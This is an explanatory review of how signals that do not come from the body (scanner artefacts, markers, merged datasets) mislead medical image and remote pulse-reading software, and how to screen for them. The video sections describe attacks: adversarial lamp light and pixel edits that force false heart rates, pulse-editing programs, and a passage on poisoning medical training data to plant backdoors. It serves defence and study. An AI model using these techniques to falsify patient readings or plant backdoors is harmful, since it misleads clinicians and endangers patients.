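# Altered medical images, patient videos and training datasets: how signals that do not come from the body mislead automated diagnosis, and how to screen for them

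## How software reads medical images, and how a signal from outside the body enters

Automated diagnosis software estimates from an X-ray, scan, photograph or video whether a patient has a disease or how severe it is. Most current systems are neural networks, which are programs containing millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers by running the program on many images that already have a recorded diagnosis. The program receives each image as a grid of pixel values, with no description of what a tumour looks like, so any pattern in the grid that correlates with the diagnosis can affect its output, whether the pattern comes from the patient or from something else.

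Much of a medical image comes from something other than the patient's body. Radiographers place lead letters beside the patient to mark left and right, scanners add noise, surgeons leave tubes and clips behind, and a person with editing software can add or remove a lesion. A non-physiological signal is a pattern that the patient's body or disease did not produce. Most of these signals are usually harmless. To show how they enter, this section follows a single image from the machine to the doctor, and then a dataset from the hospital to the finished model.

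### From the body to a decision

In a chest X-ray, the beam passes through the patient and hits a detector, whose electronics turn the remaining radiation into numbers. The machine's software then adjusts the contrast before anyone sees a picture. Each step can leave a trace in the image. *Run length encoding based wavelet features for COVID-19 detection in X-rays* defines an artefact as something visible on a radiograph that is not really there and that results from a fault in the imaging chain. The common faults it lists include scattered radiation, wrong exposure, dust, dead pixels and the ghost of an earlier image on a plate that the plate reader failed to erase. Monitor wires and clothing also show up in X-rays.

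The machine then saves the image in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The file also has a header with data about the patient and the scanner. Some equipment also burns text, such as a name or a date, into the pixels. The file goes to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores images for radiologists to view. The hospital may compress the file there to save space, and anyone with access to the archive could change it.

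Routing software connects the image archive to the models. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which six Canadian hospitals have installed. A control panel queries the archive, usually every 60 seconds, and picks out eligible studies by their DICOM metadata. It copies them to a local server and sends them to models according to the hospital's rules. The result goes back into the archive as a report or as an outline on the scan, and the doctor sees it in the viewer. *MAIA* (2025) describes a second platform that works in much the same way.

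The metadata therefore determine which images each model receives, and a wrong entry can cause a misleading result even if the image is unaltered. At the Montreal Heart Institute, the platform generated 607 jobs for its heart models in about six weeks of summer 2026. Of these, 92 failed, all because the study contained no images of the type the model needed. The software rejected these jobs before the model ran, so they produced no misleading results. It did not catch other mix-ups. Of 140 negative ratings that clinicians gave in a 13-week period, 19 cited the wrong image series or the wrong side of the body. Clinicians rated only about 15% of reports and looked at doubtful cases more often than clear ones, so these ratings cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

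The software usually crops and shrinks an image before the network processes it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used chest X-rays reduced to 320 by 320 pixels, while hospital originals often measure more than 2,000 pixels a side. Shrinking an image this much may make a faint nodule nearly disappear but leave a bright lead letter intact.

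The network outputs a number, a threshold turns that number into a flag, and a person usually takes over from there. The output influences some people more than others. One of the Montreal models, DeepRV, grades the function of the right side of the heart from video of the coronary arteries. Kadoury and colleagues report that with its help, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. Readers who rely on a model that heavily would presumably also repeat its errors, though these figures don't measure that.

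In a few places, patients get a result before any doctor has looked at their images. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an app that reads photographs prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and take a "five-angle face scan", according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes photographs taken in different lighting. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the app computes an "acne severity score" from the images, and adds that severe cases go to a human doctor.

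Physician review loosens in stages. Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, of up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician checks each case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval, ABC News reports. This is a reasonable test of whether the software judges skin as a doctor would, but a weaker test of whether the photograph shows the skin accurately. If the physicians judge from the same pictures, a phone filter that smooths the skin may mislead them too, and agreement would stay high. The contract, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026),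 disclaims any state endorsement and lists integrity checks on software and information among the expected security measures. Such a check can confirm that a file has not changed since it arrived, but it cannot detect a filter applied before the upload.

### From the archive to a trained model

The network in that chain got its numbers from a dataset, which has a longer and less orderly history than a single image. A research group or company collects images from one or more archives, and someone attaches a diagnosis to each. Someone else may merge these images with older datasets. Engineers then split the combined collection into a training set and a test set.

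Datasets built from archived images include whatever objects those images show. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) reports hand-made labels for 22,012 images from EMBED, a public collection of 398,458 mammograms. Circular skin markers appeared on 22% of the labelled images, triangular markers on 5%, breast implants on 8%, the structures used for special magnification or compression views on 6%, and devices such as pacemakers on 1%. A model helped to pick part of the sample by proposing likely cases, so these percentages do not apply to the full collection. EMBED came with no record of markers, implants or devices, and its one relevant tag, for compression views, missed many such views. *DermArtifactDB* now supplies similar artefact labels for three public collections of skin images, in separate files that users must match to the images by name.

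Merging datasets adds faults that no single image contains. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* describes a public set of brain scans that combines three sources, two of which lack detailed provenance (a record of where a file came from and what people did to it). It also describes a set of chest X-rays in which the normal and pneumonia images came from children aged one to five at a hospital in Guangzhou, while the COVID-19 images came from other public datasets. In such a set, any feature that distinguishes the Guangzhou children from the other patients, such as ribcage size, can predict the COVID-19 label. Because older datasets overlap, merging them can also put the same scan in both the training and test data. *Dataset Collections* (2026), which assembled 565,000 three-dimensional images from existing sets, warns that such merging breaks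 the independence of training and test data and makes models look better than they are.

Some of the images used to test software were collected for teaching people. MedPix, a collection for doctors, nurses and students, holds about 59,000 images from more than 12,000 cases, according to *A Novel Image Processing Approach to Enhancement and Compression of X-ray Images*, which tested a compression method on one of them. Teaching images often carry an arrow that points at the finding. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened about 7,700 image-based medical exam questions from six sets and flagged 856 as strong candidates for containing a mark that hints at the answer.

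People can also add such signals on purpose. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, lists staff whose ordinary work lets them contribute to training data, among them radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators. The paper analyses who could do this, drawing on 41 published studies and eight invented scenarios, and documents no actual incident. A model's own output is another entry point. Models write their results into the archive, and on PACS-AI a doctor's corrections to a model's outlines can be used to retrain it, so some of that output may end up in later training data.

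### What counts as a non-physiological signal

The definition is based on a signal's origin, so it includes ordinary scanner noise. Noise is in every image, and radiologists are used to it. It becomes a problem when it differs between sick and healthy patients, even if nobody can see the difference. This can happen when most of the sick patients come from one hospital with one make of scanner. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses noise to imitate scanner effects, and small squares to imitate hospital tags and treatment devices. Its illustration had to exaggerate the noise to make it visible.

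A signal from outside the body can still be true and useful. The letter on a side marker, for example, shows the radiologist which lung is the left one. But its typeface and position can also reveal which hospital the image came from.

File compression is more awkward. It leaves faint block edges, which the body did not produce, but it also throws away detail that the body did produce, and a missing pattern is hard to call a pattern. The sensible reading is to compare the picture with the one the same body would have given without the interference, and to count whatever the interference added or took away. An erased tumour then counts for the same reason as an inserted one. (Mammography uses the word in another sense, for the plate that flattens the breast. The edge of the plate is a non-physiological signal; the flattened tissue is still the patient's.)

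A chest drain is a tube that lets air or fluid out of the chest. It lies inside the body, but its shadow on the X-ray comes from a piece of plastic, so it falls under the definition. It is also closely tied to disease, because doctors insert it when, for example, a lung has collapsed. A drain is therefore good evidence that the patient had a collapsed lung but poor evidence of an untreated one, which is why researchers have studied drains as a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, and that a model comes to rely on. Wang and colleagues argue that one can identify a shortcut only relative to a task, since a chest tube may be the subject of a question and an arrow may define what the reader should look at. They checked their exam questions for devices and traces of treatment, confirmed 9 cases as shortcut risks and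 left 48 as borderline.

A patient's sex, by contrast, is a physiological signal, because the body itself produces the differences that appear on a chest X-ray. It can still mislead a network. If most of the sick patients in a training set are men, the network can score men higher whatever their lungs look like. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible shortcuts that researchers have found, from skin markings to chest drains, and also cites work in which networks picked up cues not obvious to humans. Whether a signal comes from the body is therefore a separate question from whether a model uses it as a shortcut. A side marker is non-physiological but harmless if no model relies on it, while a chest drain may be both non-physiological and a shortcut.

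### Accident or intent, training data or the image being read

Two questions sort the cases for practical purposes: whether someone meant to mislead, and where the signal first entered.

| | First enters the training data | First enters the image being read |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | One hospital's markers appear mostly on sick patients; a merged set draws its healthy images from children | A lamp flickers during a face video and produces a false pulse; dust lies on the plate reader |
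| **Intent to mislead** | Someone plants altered or mislabelled examples (data poisoning) | Someone edits a lesion into or out of a scan, or submits an image that a generator produced |

The lower row covers only changes intended to mislead. If a team adds synthetic images in good faith to enlarge a small dataset, and the images carry traces of the generator, the result is still an accident. Some faults involve both columns. An attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but the fault appears only when a chosen pattern is in the image. It belongs under training data because it begins there. An accidental shortcut works the same way without an attacker.

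How far the damage spreads depends on where the signal enters. An edited scan affects one reading. Abtahi contrasts this with poisoning, which embeds a false association in the model's parameters, so the error recurs with every patient who fits the pattern. The two need separate checks, because inspecting incoming files will not reveal a fault in the model, and auditing the training data will not catch an edit to a new scan. Intent also matters, because a forger may adapt to a screening test, unlike an accidental source such as dust.

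### How researchers measure accuracy

To train a network, a computer shows it an image, compares its output with the label and slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. A common measure of error, which Müller and Berens also used, is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It penalizes confident mistakes far more than hesitant ones. The average penalty is lowest when the network's predicted probability of disease for each kind of image equals the proportion of training images of that kind that belong to sick patients. If half of the images that look a certain way belong to sick patients, the network minimizes its penalty by answering 50%, whatever makes the images look that way.

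Engineers keep some images out of training as a test set, because a network can score well on images it was trained on just by memorising them. They use the test set to measure sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are sick and both figures are 90%. The software flags 90 of the sick but also 90 of the 900 healthy, so half of its alarms are false.

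Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, and lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUROC does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random sick case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, a model can have an excellent AUROC and still assign a 40% risk to every patient whose true risk is 10%. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match actual rates of disease. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% have the disease.

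All of these measures describe the model's performance on one test set. If the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, they contain the same markers in the same proportions, and a model that relies on the markers will score well.

### Why a meaningless marker shifts a diagnosis

Suppose a marker appears on 80% of the training images of sick patients and 10% of those of healthy ones, perhaps because the ward for serious cases has its own X-ray machine with its own lead letter. A model that used only the letter would detect disease with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Its AUROC would be 0.85, because if one sick and one healthy image are picked at random, only the sick one has the letter 72% of the time, and the 26% of pairs that tie count half. For comparison, one of the Montreal heart models that Kadoury and colleagues describe reached 0.84 on its main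 task with real patients.

What the letter does to a score follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A risk of 10% means one sick person for every nine healthy ones, or odds of 1/9. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence occurs among the sick divided by how often it occurs among the healthy. With two pieces of evidence, the marker and the rest of the image, one needs the ratio for the combination. If the two are independent given the disease, meaning that among the sick the marker is no commoner on one kind of image than on another, and likewise among the healthy, the combined ratio splits into a product:

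odds after = odds before × ratio of the image × ratio of the marker

When the marker is present, its ratio is 0.80/0.10 = 8. When it is missing, the ratio is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, because a missing letter was evidence of health in the training data.

The model is then used at a second hospital, where radiographers use the marker without regard to disease. One patient has a 10% risk and an image that is equally likely with or without the disease, so its ratio is 1. With the marker, the odds become 1/9 × 8 = 0.89, a score of 47%. Without it, they become 1/9 × 0.22 = 0.025, a score of 2.4%. The correct score in both cases is 10%. The second row below repeats the calculation for an image with real signs of disease, which are five times more common in patients with the disease.

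| Image | Correct score | Score with marker | Score without marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (ratio 1) | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Suspicious (ratio 5) | 36% | 82% | 11% |

The model scores the suspicious image without a letter at 11% and the neutral image with one at 47%, so the patient with signs of disease ranks below the patient with none. If the hospital recalls everyone who scores above 20%, it recalls the wrong patient. The odds are 36 times higher with the letter than without it, so the evidence in the image would have to raise the odds by the same factor to make up for a missing letter. Missing markers deserve as much attention as present ones, and they are harder to notice because people rarely check an ordinary X-ray for what is absent.

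The calculation assumes that the network has learned the training proportions exactly and that the pieces of evidence are independent. The second assumption often fails. If radiographers put a skin marker on a lump they can feel, the marker and the visible lump tend to occur together, so multiplying their ratios counts some of the evidence twice.

Müller and Berens ran an experiment close to this calculation, with patient sex in place of the marker. From a public set of chest X-rays, they selected training images so that 95% showed either a male patient with fluid around the lung or a female patient with a clear chest. Being male therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 19. The network reached an AUROC of 0.79 both on the standard test images and on a selection in which sex and disease were unrelated. When they reversed the link, so that most of the sick patients were women, the AUROC fell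 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Another network, which they trained with extra copies of the rare combinations, reached 0.88 on the selection in which sex and disease were unrelated. The shortcut had therefore lowered the AUROC by 0.09 even on those images, and the standard test score did not reveal the loss.

They repeated the exercise on retinal scans, this time with a truly non-physiological signal, a filter that imitates scanner noise. The AUROC was 0.99 on clean images, 0.92 when the filter was applied to sick and healthy alike, and 0.74 when the link was reversed, though the last figure varied widely between training runs. A 95% link is stronger than most datasets would contain by chance. On a simpler task, telling low handwritten digits from high ones, corrections for the shortcut helped little until the link passed about 85%. The formula suggests a reason. When the image is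 nearly decisive, with a ratio of 1,000, for example, a missing marker lowers the score only from 99% to 96%. For the faintly suspicious X-ray, which is what early disease tends to look like, the same missing marker lowers the score from 36% to 11%.

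## Experiments on patient video: false pulse readings

During a video call with a doctor, software can estimate the patient's pulse from the picture. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face and changes the skin's colour very slightly. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) measures these changes with an ordinary camera. *An open-source remote heart rate imaging method with practical apparatus and algorithms* traces the method's popularity to Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson, who got accurate heart rates from a consumer camera in normal room light. Telemedicine companies like rPPG because the patient needs no equipment. But the colour changes are too small to see, so neither doctor nor patient would notice if something other than blood produced them.

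### From skin colour to heart rate

*R2I-rPPG* (Nagar, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues, 2024) divides the method into four stages. The software first finds the face and picks a region of bare skin, usually the forehead or the cheeks, which are rich in blood vessels. It then averages the colour over that region, giving one number each for red, green and blue in every frame.

In the third stage the software combines the three series into one. Haemoglobin in the blood absorbs light, and the pulse shows most strongly in green. When the patient moves or a cloud passes the window, by contrast, all three colours change in roughly the same proportion. The method called POS (plane-orthogonal-to-skin) uses this difference. It divides each colour by its own recent average to get the relative changes r, g and b, and then forms two combinations:

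g − b and g + b − 2r

If the light brightens by 1% in all three colours, both combinations are zero. A pulse changes the colours unequally, so it still appears in them. POS rescales the second combination so that it fluctuates as much as the first, then adds the two. CHROM, an older method, also uses differences between colours. Neural networks such as RPNet instead learn to extract the pulse by training on videos of people whose pulse a sensor recorded at the same time.

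In the last stage, the software uses a Fourier transform to split the combined series into rhythms of different speeds, and reports the strongest as the heart rate. The calculation does not identify where that rhythm came from. A rhythm of 1.2 cycles per second is reported as 72 beats per minute (bpm). With 30 seconds of video, the software can separate rhythms about 2 bpm apart.

Averaging the pixels makes the method possible, but also makes it easy to mislead. A pixel's brightness in each colour runs from 0 to 255 grey levels, and the pulse typically changes it by less than 1%, according to *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* (Zhou, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2025). If camera noise shifts each pixel at random by about 2 levels, a pulse of 0.2 levels is lost in a single pixel. Random errors partly cancel when averaged, so the noise in an average of n independent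 pixels falls by a factor of √n. For a face image of 64 by 64 pixels, it falls to 2/64, or about 0.03 levels, which makes the pulse about six times as large as the noise. Thirty seconds of video help further, because the noise spreads over all frequencies while the pulse stays at one frequency. Over 900 frames, the noise at any single frequency is about 0.0015 levels.

Any other rhythm in the video benefits in the same way. Suppose the real pulse moves the average by 0.2 levels out of 255, 70 times a minute, and a flickering coloured light moves it by 0.4 levels, 120 times a minute. A viewer would not see a change of 0.4 levels. But if the colour step preserves both signals equally well, the flicker has four times the power of the pulse, because power is proportional to the square of the size of the change, and the software reports 120 beats per minute.

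Such a flicker can arise by accident. A lamp on European mains current brightens 100 times a second, far too fast for a heartbeat. But a camera running at 24.5 frames a second records each frame at a slightly later point in the lamp's cycle. The lamp completes 4.08 cycles between frames, and the extra 0.08 adds up to two cycles a second, so the video flickers 120 times a minute. The effect disappears if each exposure lasts a whole number of lamp cycles. POS would also cancel most of it if the lamp were white, but much less if the light changed colour.

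### Adding a false rhythm on purpose

In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) were the first to show that someone could deliberately produce a false reading. They tested RPNet on videos of 11 people whose true pulse had been recorded with a finger sensor. On the original videos, RPNet was off by 2.1 bpm on average. They then changed each pixel's colour values by at most one level, aiming for twelve false heart rates from 20 to 240 bpm. RPNet's readings matched the false targets almost exactly, and its average error against the true pulse rose to 67.8 bpm.

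That version assumed an attacker who knew the network's internal numbers and had the recording. Speth and colleagues therefore also tried changes closer to what a lamp could do, which were the same across the whole frame, only added light, or were made without using the person's real pulse. The error stayed between 63 and 73 bpm across all versions.

The size of these errors mostly reflects the choice of targets. If a reading matches its target, the error is the distance from the target to the true pulse, and for a person with a pulse of 80 the twelve targets are 70 bpm away on average. The distance between the readings and their targets is more informative. It was only about 5 bpm, even when the changes were made without accounting for the person's real pulse.

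In the second experiment, Speth and colleagues placed a small coloured lamp close to the faces of four people, outside the camera's view, and recorded five two-minute videos of each person. One video had no added light. In the other four, the light was meant to produce false pulse readings of 40, 120, 200 and 300 bpm. They had designed the light pattern to mislead RPNet, but they also ran the videos through POS and CHROM.

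| Method | Error without added light | Error with added light | "Success rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 0.06 bpm | 26.9 bpm | 29.8% |
| POS | 0.07 bpm | 102.8 bpm | 93.0% |
| CHROM | 0.16 bpm | 2.7 bpm | 5.9% |

"Success rate" here means the share of the time in which the reading was closer to the target than to the true pulse. This standard is generous, since a reading of 140 counts as a success when the true pulse is 70 and the target is 200, even though it misses the target by 60. RPNet's average also obscures large differences between videos. Its readings stayed near the true pulse in most videos but were almost completely wrong in a few, probably depending on how close the lamp was.

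CHROM seems to have held up largely because of a filter. Its standard version discards rhythms below 42 and above 240 bpm after the colour step, and two of the four targets, 40 and 300 bpm, lie outside that range. When Speth and colleagues removed the filter, CHROM's error rose to 86.3 bpm, and when they moved it to the end of the calculation, the error was 36.3 bpm. CHROM also partly resisted the targets inside the range, which the filter alone does not explain. The POS figure includes targets of 300 bpm, a rate that a simple range check would reject in a seated adult. The table therefore overstates the difference between the two colour methods, and a fairer test would have given both the same filter.

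The team then shone the lamp on a 3D-printed mask, which has no blood in it. RPNet's pulse readings stayed within 2 bpm of the target the whole time. The false pulse was weaker than a live person's, which might help a detector.

The experiment on four people sitting still under steady room light, with a lamp just below the chin, shows that the effect exists, but it is too small to estimate how often the effect would work on patients, who move about and sit at different distances from the camera. Later work covers more situations. *Oulu Remote-Photoplethysmography Physical Domain Attacks Database (ORPDAD)* presents a test collection of videos with three kinds of physical interference: lighting, movement and concealment. *Lighting is Unreliable* describes a digital attack that estimates the lighting in a recorded video and alters it enough to mislead leading heart-rate methods while the picture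 still looks natural.

### Editing the pulse in a recording

Much of the work on changing the pulse in videos has a benign purpose. A video of a face can reveal a person's heart rate without their consent, for example in a negotiation, and some researchers want to prevent this. In *PulseEdit*, Chen, Liao and Wu (2022) built a program that makes small changes to the skin pixels to erase the pulse or replace it with another. They tested it on 60 videos of ten people who sat still, talked or moved their heads, and measured the results with five rPPG methods, three based on signal processing and two on neural networks.

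When Chen and colleagues erased the pulse from videos with strong enough edits, all five methods missed the true pulse by more than 10 bpm. When they replaced it with a pulse of 120 bpm, the readings came within 1 bpm of 120 in uncompressed video and within 10 bpm after ordinary MPEG-4 compression. Stronger edits are easier to see. In a survey with 28 responses, people tried to tell the original videos from the edited ones. The share of correct answers fell abruptly at a medium edit strength, which the team then adopted.

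PhysioLatent, a program by Zhou and colleagues, uses a neural network to compress the video into an internal code, combines this code with a written request such as a heart rate of 100 bpm, and rebuilds the face. On the same public collection that Chen and colleagues used, the rebuilt videos gave readings that differed from the requested rate by about 10 bpm on average. When the requested rate was 120 bpm, readings from seven rPPG methods differed from it by averages of 10 to 15 bpm, compared with 37 to 57 bpm before the edit.

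Zhou and colleagues also report that PhysioLatent beat PulseEdit on that collection, with an error of 10.4 bpm against 16.7. But they had to rebuild PulseEdit from its published description, and Chen and colleagues had reported errors of no more than 1 bpm for the original on uncompressed video. The rebuilt version may be worse than the original, so the comparison doesn't settle which program is more accurate.

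An error of 10 bpm is large for a medical instrument, but a forger can tolerate it. Doctors usually call a resting pulse above 100 tachycardia, so a program set to produce a reading of 120 can be off by 10 and still make a normal pulse look like tachycardia. Zhou and colleagues warn about falsified insurance claims and medical records. Their experiments, like all the others here, took place in a laboratory and are not evidence that anyone has tampered with a consultation.

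PhysioLatent has weaknesses that a screening test might use. Sometimes the original pulse remains alongside the new one, so the frequency plot has two peaks. The program also imitates a perfectly regular wave, whereas the interval between real heartbeats varies. Neither clue is conclusive, since a lamp can add a second peak to an unaltered video and noise can hide the natural variation.

### The pulse of a generated face

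Face-swapping software takes a video of one person, the driver, and redraws each frame with another person's face while keeping the driver's movements and expressions. Good software can also preserve the driver's pulse signal. Deepfake researchers long assumed that generating a face would destroy this signal, and several groups built detectors on that assumption, which no longer holds for such software.

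Researchers tested this by filming twelve people in a studio, measuring the pulse of some of them with contact sensors, and swapping other faces onto the recordings. In the genuine videos, the pulse read from the video (rPPG) was off by 1.8 bpm on average. In the swapped videos, it differed from the pulse of the person filmed (the driver) by 1.9 bpm with one program and 3.2 bpm with another, presumably because the software copies the small brightness changes in the driver's face. The signal was weaker than in the genuine videos but strong enough to give a normal heart rate. In an older, lower-quality public dataset, the match between the fake's pulse and the driver's varied from none to very close, which may be one reason earlier researchers saw no pulse in fakes.

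Some of the older detectors may never have depended on the pulse. FakeCatcher, a well-known example, separated real and fake videos better when it used frequencies above any human heart rate. Blood flow contributes little at those frequencies, so the program was probably relying on noise or traces of processing. That would be shortcut learning in the detector itself.

A plausible pulse reading therefore proves only that the skin pixels contain a rhythm in the normal range. The printed mask produced such a rhythm without any blood flow. In a face swap, the rhythm comes from the driver's blood, so a doctor would see one person and read the heart rate of another. A genuine, unaltered face may also carry an edited pulse. A missing pulse may mean that the face is synthetic, but poor light, heavy compression or a privacy program like PulseEdit can also remove it.

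### Errors without any tampering

To recognise tampering, we need to know how often pulse readings are wrong without it. Acharya, Saakyan and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of remote photoplethysmography under low illumination and elevated heart rates*, filmed 45 people at Bielefeld University in bright and dim light, at rest and after exercises such as push-ups. Their pulses ranged from 54 to 141 bpm. The team compared readings from eight rPPG methods, four of them neural networks, with those from a finger sensor.

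Five of the eight methods did significantly worse at high heart rates, defined as an average above 80 bpm. The comparison used the 21 people who were below 80 bpm at rest and above it after exercise. The median increase in error for the five methods was between 0 and 0.73 bpm, which is too small to matter to a doctor. Bielefeld University's press release, *Contactless Pulse Measurement Falters at High Heart Rates*, says that accuracy "drops sharply", but the paper's own figures show a much milder drop for most methods.

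The press release is more accurate about neural networks trained on one collection of videos and tested on another. PhysNet, trained on a public set of ten people, had a median error increase of 13.6 bpm at high heart rates. Another network, rPPGNet, was off by 15 to 18 bpm across all the Bielefeld videos, depending on its training set, while a dummy program that always gave the average heart rate of its training data was off by only 10.8 bpm. But TS-CAN transferred well, with an error of about 1.1 bpm, so "neural networks fail at high heart rates" is too broad a conclusion. A developer needs to know whether a particular network, trained on particular videos, works on the patients who will use it.

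The accuracy of the simpler methods also depended on the video collection. POS had the lowest error of the eight methods on the Bielefeld videos, 1.1 bpm, but its error on the public COHFACE collection was 11.8 bpm, worse than the dummy's. A single reading that is wrong by 10 or 12 bpm is therefore weak evidence of tampering, although most of the deliberate changes described above caused much larger errors.

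Dim light had little effect in Bielefeld, where the lamps were steady and the camera was good, but measuring a pulse with a laptop in a living room is harder. *Evaluation of Remote Photoplethysmography Measurement Conditions toward Telemedicine Applications* (Tohma, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) examines the direction of the light, the camera's frame rate and body movement as further sources of error. *Lighting effects on optimal facial regions for remote heart rate measurement* (Li, Elgendi and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 regions of the face, because lighting affects the forehead and the cheeks differently. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Control Settings for Remote Vital Sign Measurements* (Odinaev, 2023) reports that in low light, controlled exposure gave better heart rate measurements than automatic exposure. Automatic exposure adjusts the brightness of the whole picture in response to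 the scene, so it can add changes that the skin did not produce.

All the Bielefeld participants were between 18 and 32 and had light skin (types I to III on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale). *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* (Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi, 2025) reviewed 100 rPPG studies and found that darker skin tones were significantly underrepresented. A screening test that treats a weak pulse as suspicious could flag honest patients with dark skin more often, and testing it on the usual datasets would not reveal the problem.

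Video calls compress the video, which is a particular problem for rPPG. Compression saves data by discarding differences between frames that people can't see, and the pulse is one of these differences. The PulseEdit results show that compression weakens false pulses as well as real ones.

Filters can do different kinds of damage depending on how they work. A beauty filter that blends each pixel with its neighbours hardly changes the average colour of a cheek, so the pulse may survive while a rash or the edge of a mole disappears. For a remote skin assessment that is the worse outcome, and a normal heart rate would give no warning of it. Noise reduction that blends successive frames does the opposite. It can leave a mole sharp and flatten the pulse, and a fast pulse suffers most. If the software replaces each frame by the average of ten, in a video with 30 frames a second, simple arithmetic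 gives the share of the colour change that remains:

| True pulse | Share of the colour change that remains |
|---|---|
| 60 bpm | 83% |
| 120 bpm | 42% |
| 180 bpm | 0% |

At 180 bpm, one heartbeat lasts exactly ten frames, so its bright and dark phases cancel. A slow flicker from the surroundings could then be the strongest rhythm left, and the software would report a resting pulse rate for a patient whose heart is racing. The table describes one simple type of filter. Real products are more complicated, and a clinic would have to test the ones its patients use.

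### Screening a video reading

The simplest check compares the skin with the background. A flickering lamp lights the wall as well as the face, so the software can compute the strength of each rhythm in both places and subtract the background's from the face's. One of the studio recordings used for the face swaps had a strong background rhythm at about 150 bpm. The person's pulse, about 59 bpm, was twice as strong as this noise in the genuine video but about equal to it in the swapped version. Subtracting the background made the pulse clear again.

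Checking the background for the same signal works well against accidental flicker but poorly against a deliberate attack. The lamp in the experiment by Speth and colleagues lit only a small area around the face, and PulseEdit changes only skin pixels, so neither adds the false signal to the background. The check also fails if the patient's video software blurs or replaces the background.

Another option is to compare parts of the face. Lin, Maiorana and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Photoplethysmography Manipulation in Video Forgery*, edited pulses with the program RErPPG-Net and measured the heart rate separately on the forehead and the cheeks. The errors were 1.0 and 1.2 bpm in a genuine video but 5.0 and 6.6 bpm in an edited one, where the error for the whole face was 3.3 bpm. Whether this works depends on the editing program. Chen and colleagues designed PulseEdit to change all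 parts of the face consistently, and the false rate appeared on the forehead and both cheeks. Blood flow also has a more detailed pattern across the face, which is harder to imitate. In a preliminary test, a network given maps of this pattern distinguished face swaps from genuine videos with an AUROC of 0.87.

Another check is to run several rPPG methods and compare their readings. Under the added light, POS and CHROM gave very different readings, so a program that compared them would have detected the discrepancy. Speth and colleagues suggest combining several colour methods for this reason. Agreement is weaker evidence that the pulse is real, though, because PulseEdit misled five methods and PhysioLatent misled seven.

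There is also a limit to how fast a heart rate can change. In *Adaptive physiology-informed correction for reliable remote photoplethysmography heart-rate monitoring*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that a heart rate can rise by at most 6 bpm per second and fall by at most 3. They took the limit for rising from data on 15 male runners and the limit for falling from data on 40,727 healthy people after exercise, rounding both up. If a new reading would require a faster change, their program keeps the previous one. They tested this on three public video collections and counted the 25-second stretches with an average error of at most 10 bpm.

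| Videos | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| People moving | 46% | 84% |
| Dim light | 48% | 69% |
| Sitting still in good light | 92% | 97% |

This very simple rule greatly improves readings affected by ordinary noise. But the program needs 15 seconds to settle, and if it settles on a wrong value it may stay there. In one dim video, the correction increased the average error from 47 to 53 bpm. It could also smooth away the sudden changes of an irregular heartbeat, which a cardiologist would want to see.

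Tian and colleagues tested the rule on noise, not on tampering. It would probably stop only short disturbances, because the permitted change grows with the time since the program last accepted a reading. If the last accepted reading is 70 bpm and a false rhythm of 120 bpm appears, the program rejects it at first but accepts it after about nine seconds, when a rise of 50 bpm is within the limit. The rule does not block a false rhythm that is present from the start.

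Software can also check for traces of the editing itself. Lin and colleagues trained a detector that examines both the fine noise in each frame and the pulse in different parts of the face. In a test with equal numbers of real and edited videos, it classified 88.9% correctly. Three networks that work well on ordinary deepfakes classified only 51% to 57% correctly, barely better than chance. This makes sense because those networks are designed to detect visible flaws in faces, and editing the pulse doesn't change how the face looks.

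The detector's 88.9% probably overstates what it would achieve in a clinic. The only edits in its training and test data came from RErPPG-Net, and both source collections consist of high-quality files. Chen and colleagues tested two other detectors on PulseEdit and got an AUROC above 0.99 on uncompressed video. After MPEG-4 compression, the AUROC fell by more than 0.4 for one detector and more than 0.2 for the other, even though much of the false pulse survived. Almost all video calls use this kind of compression.

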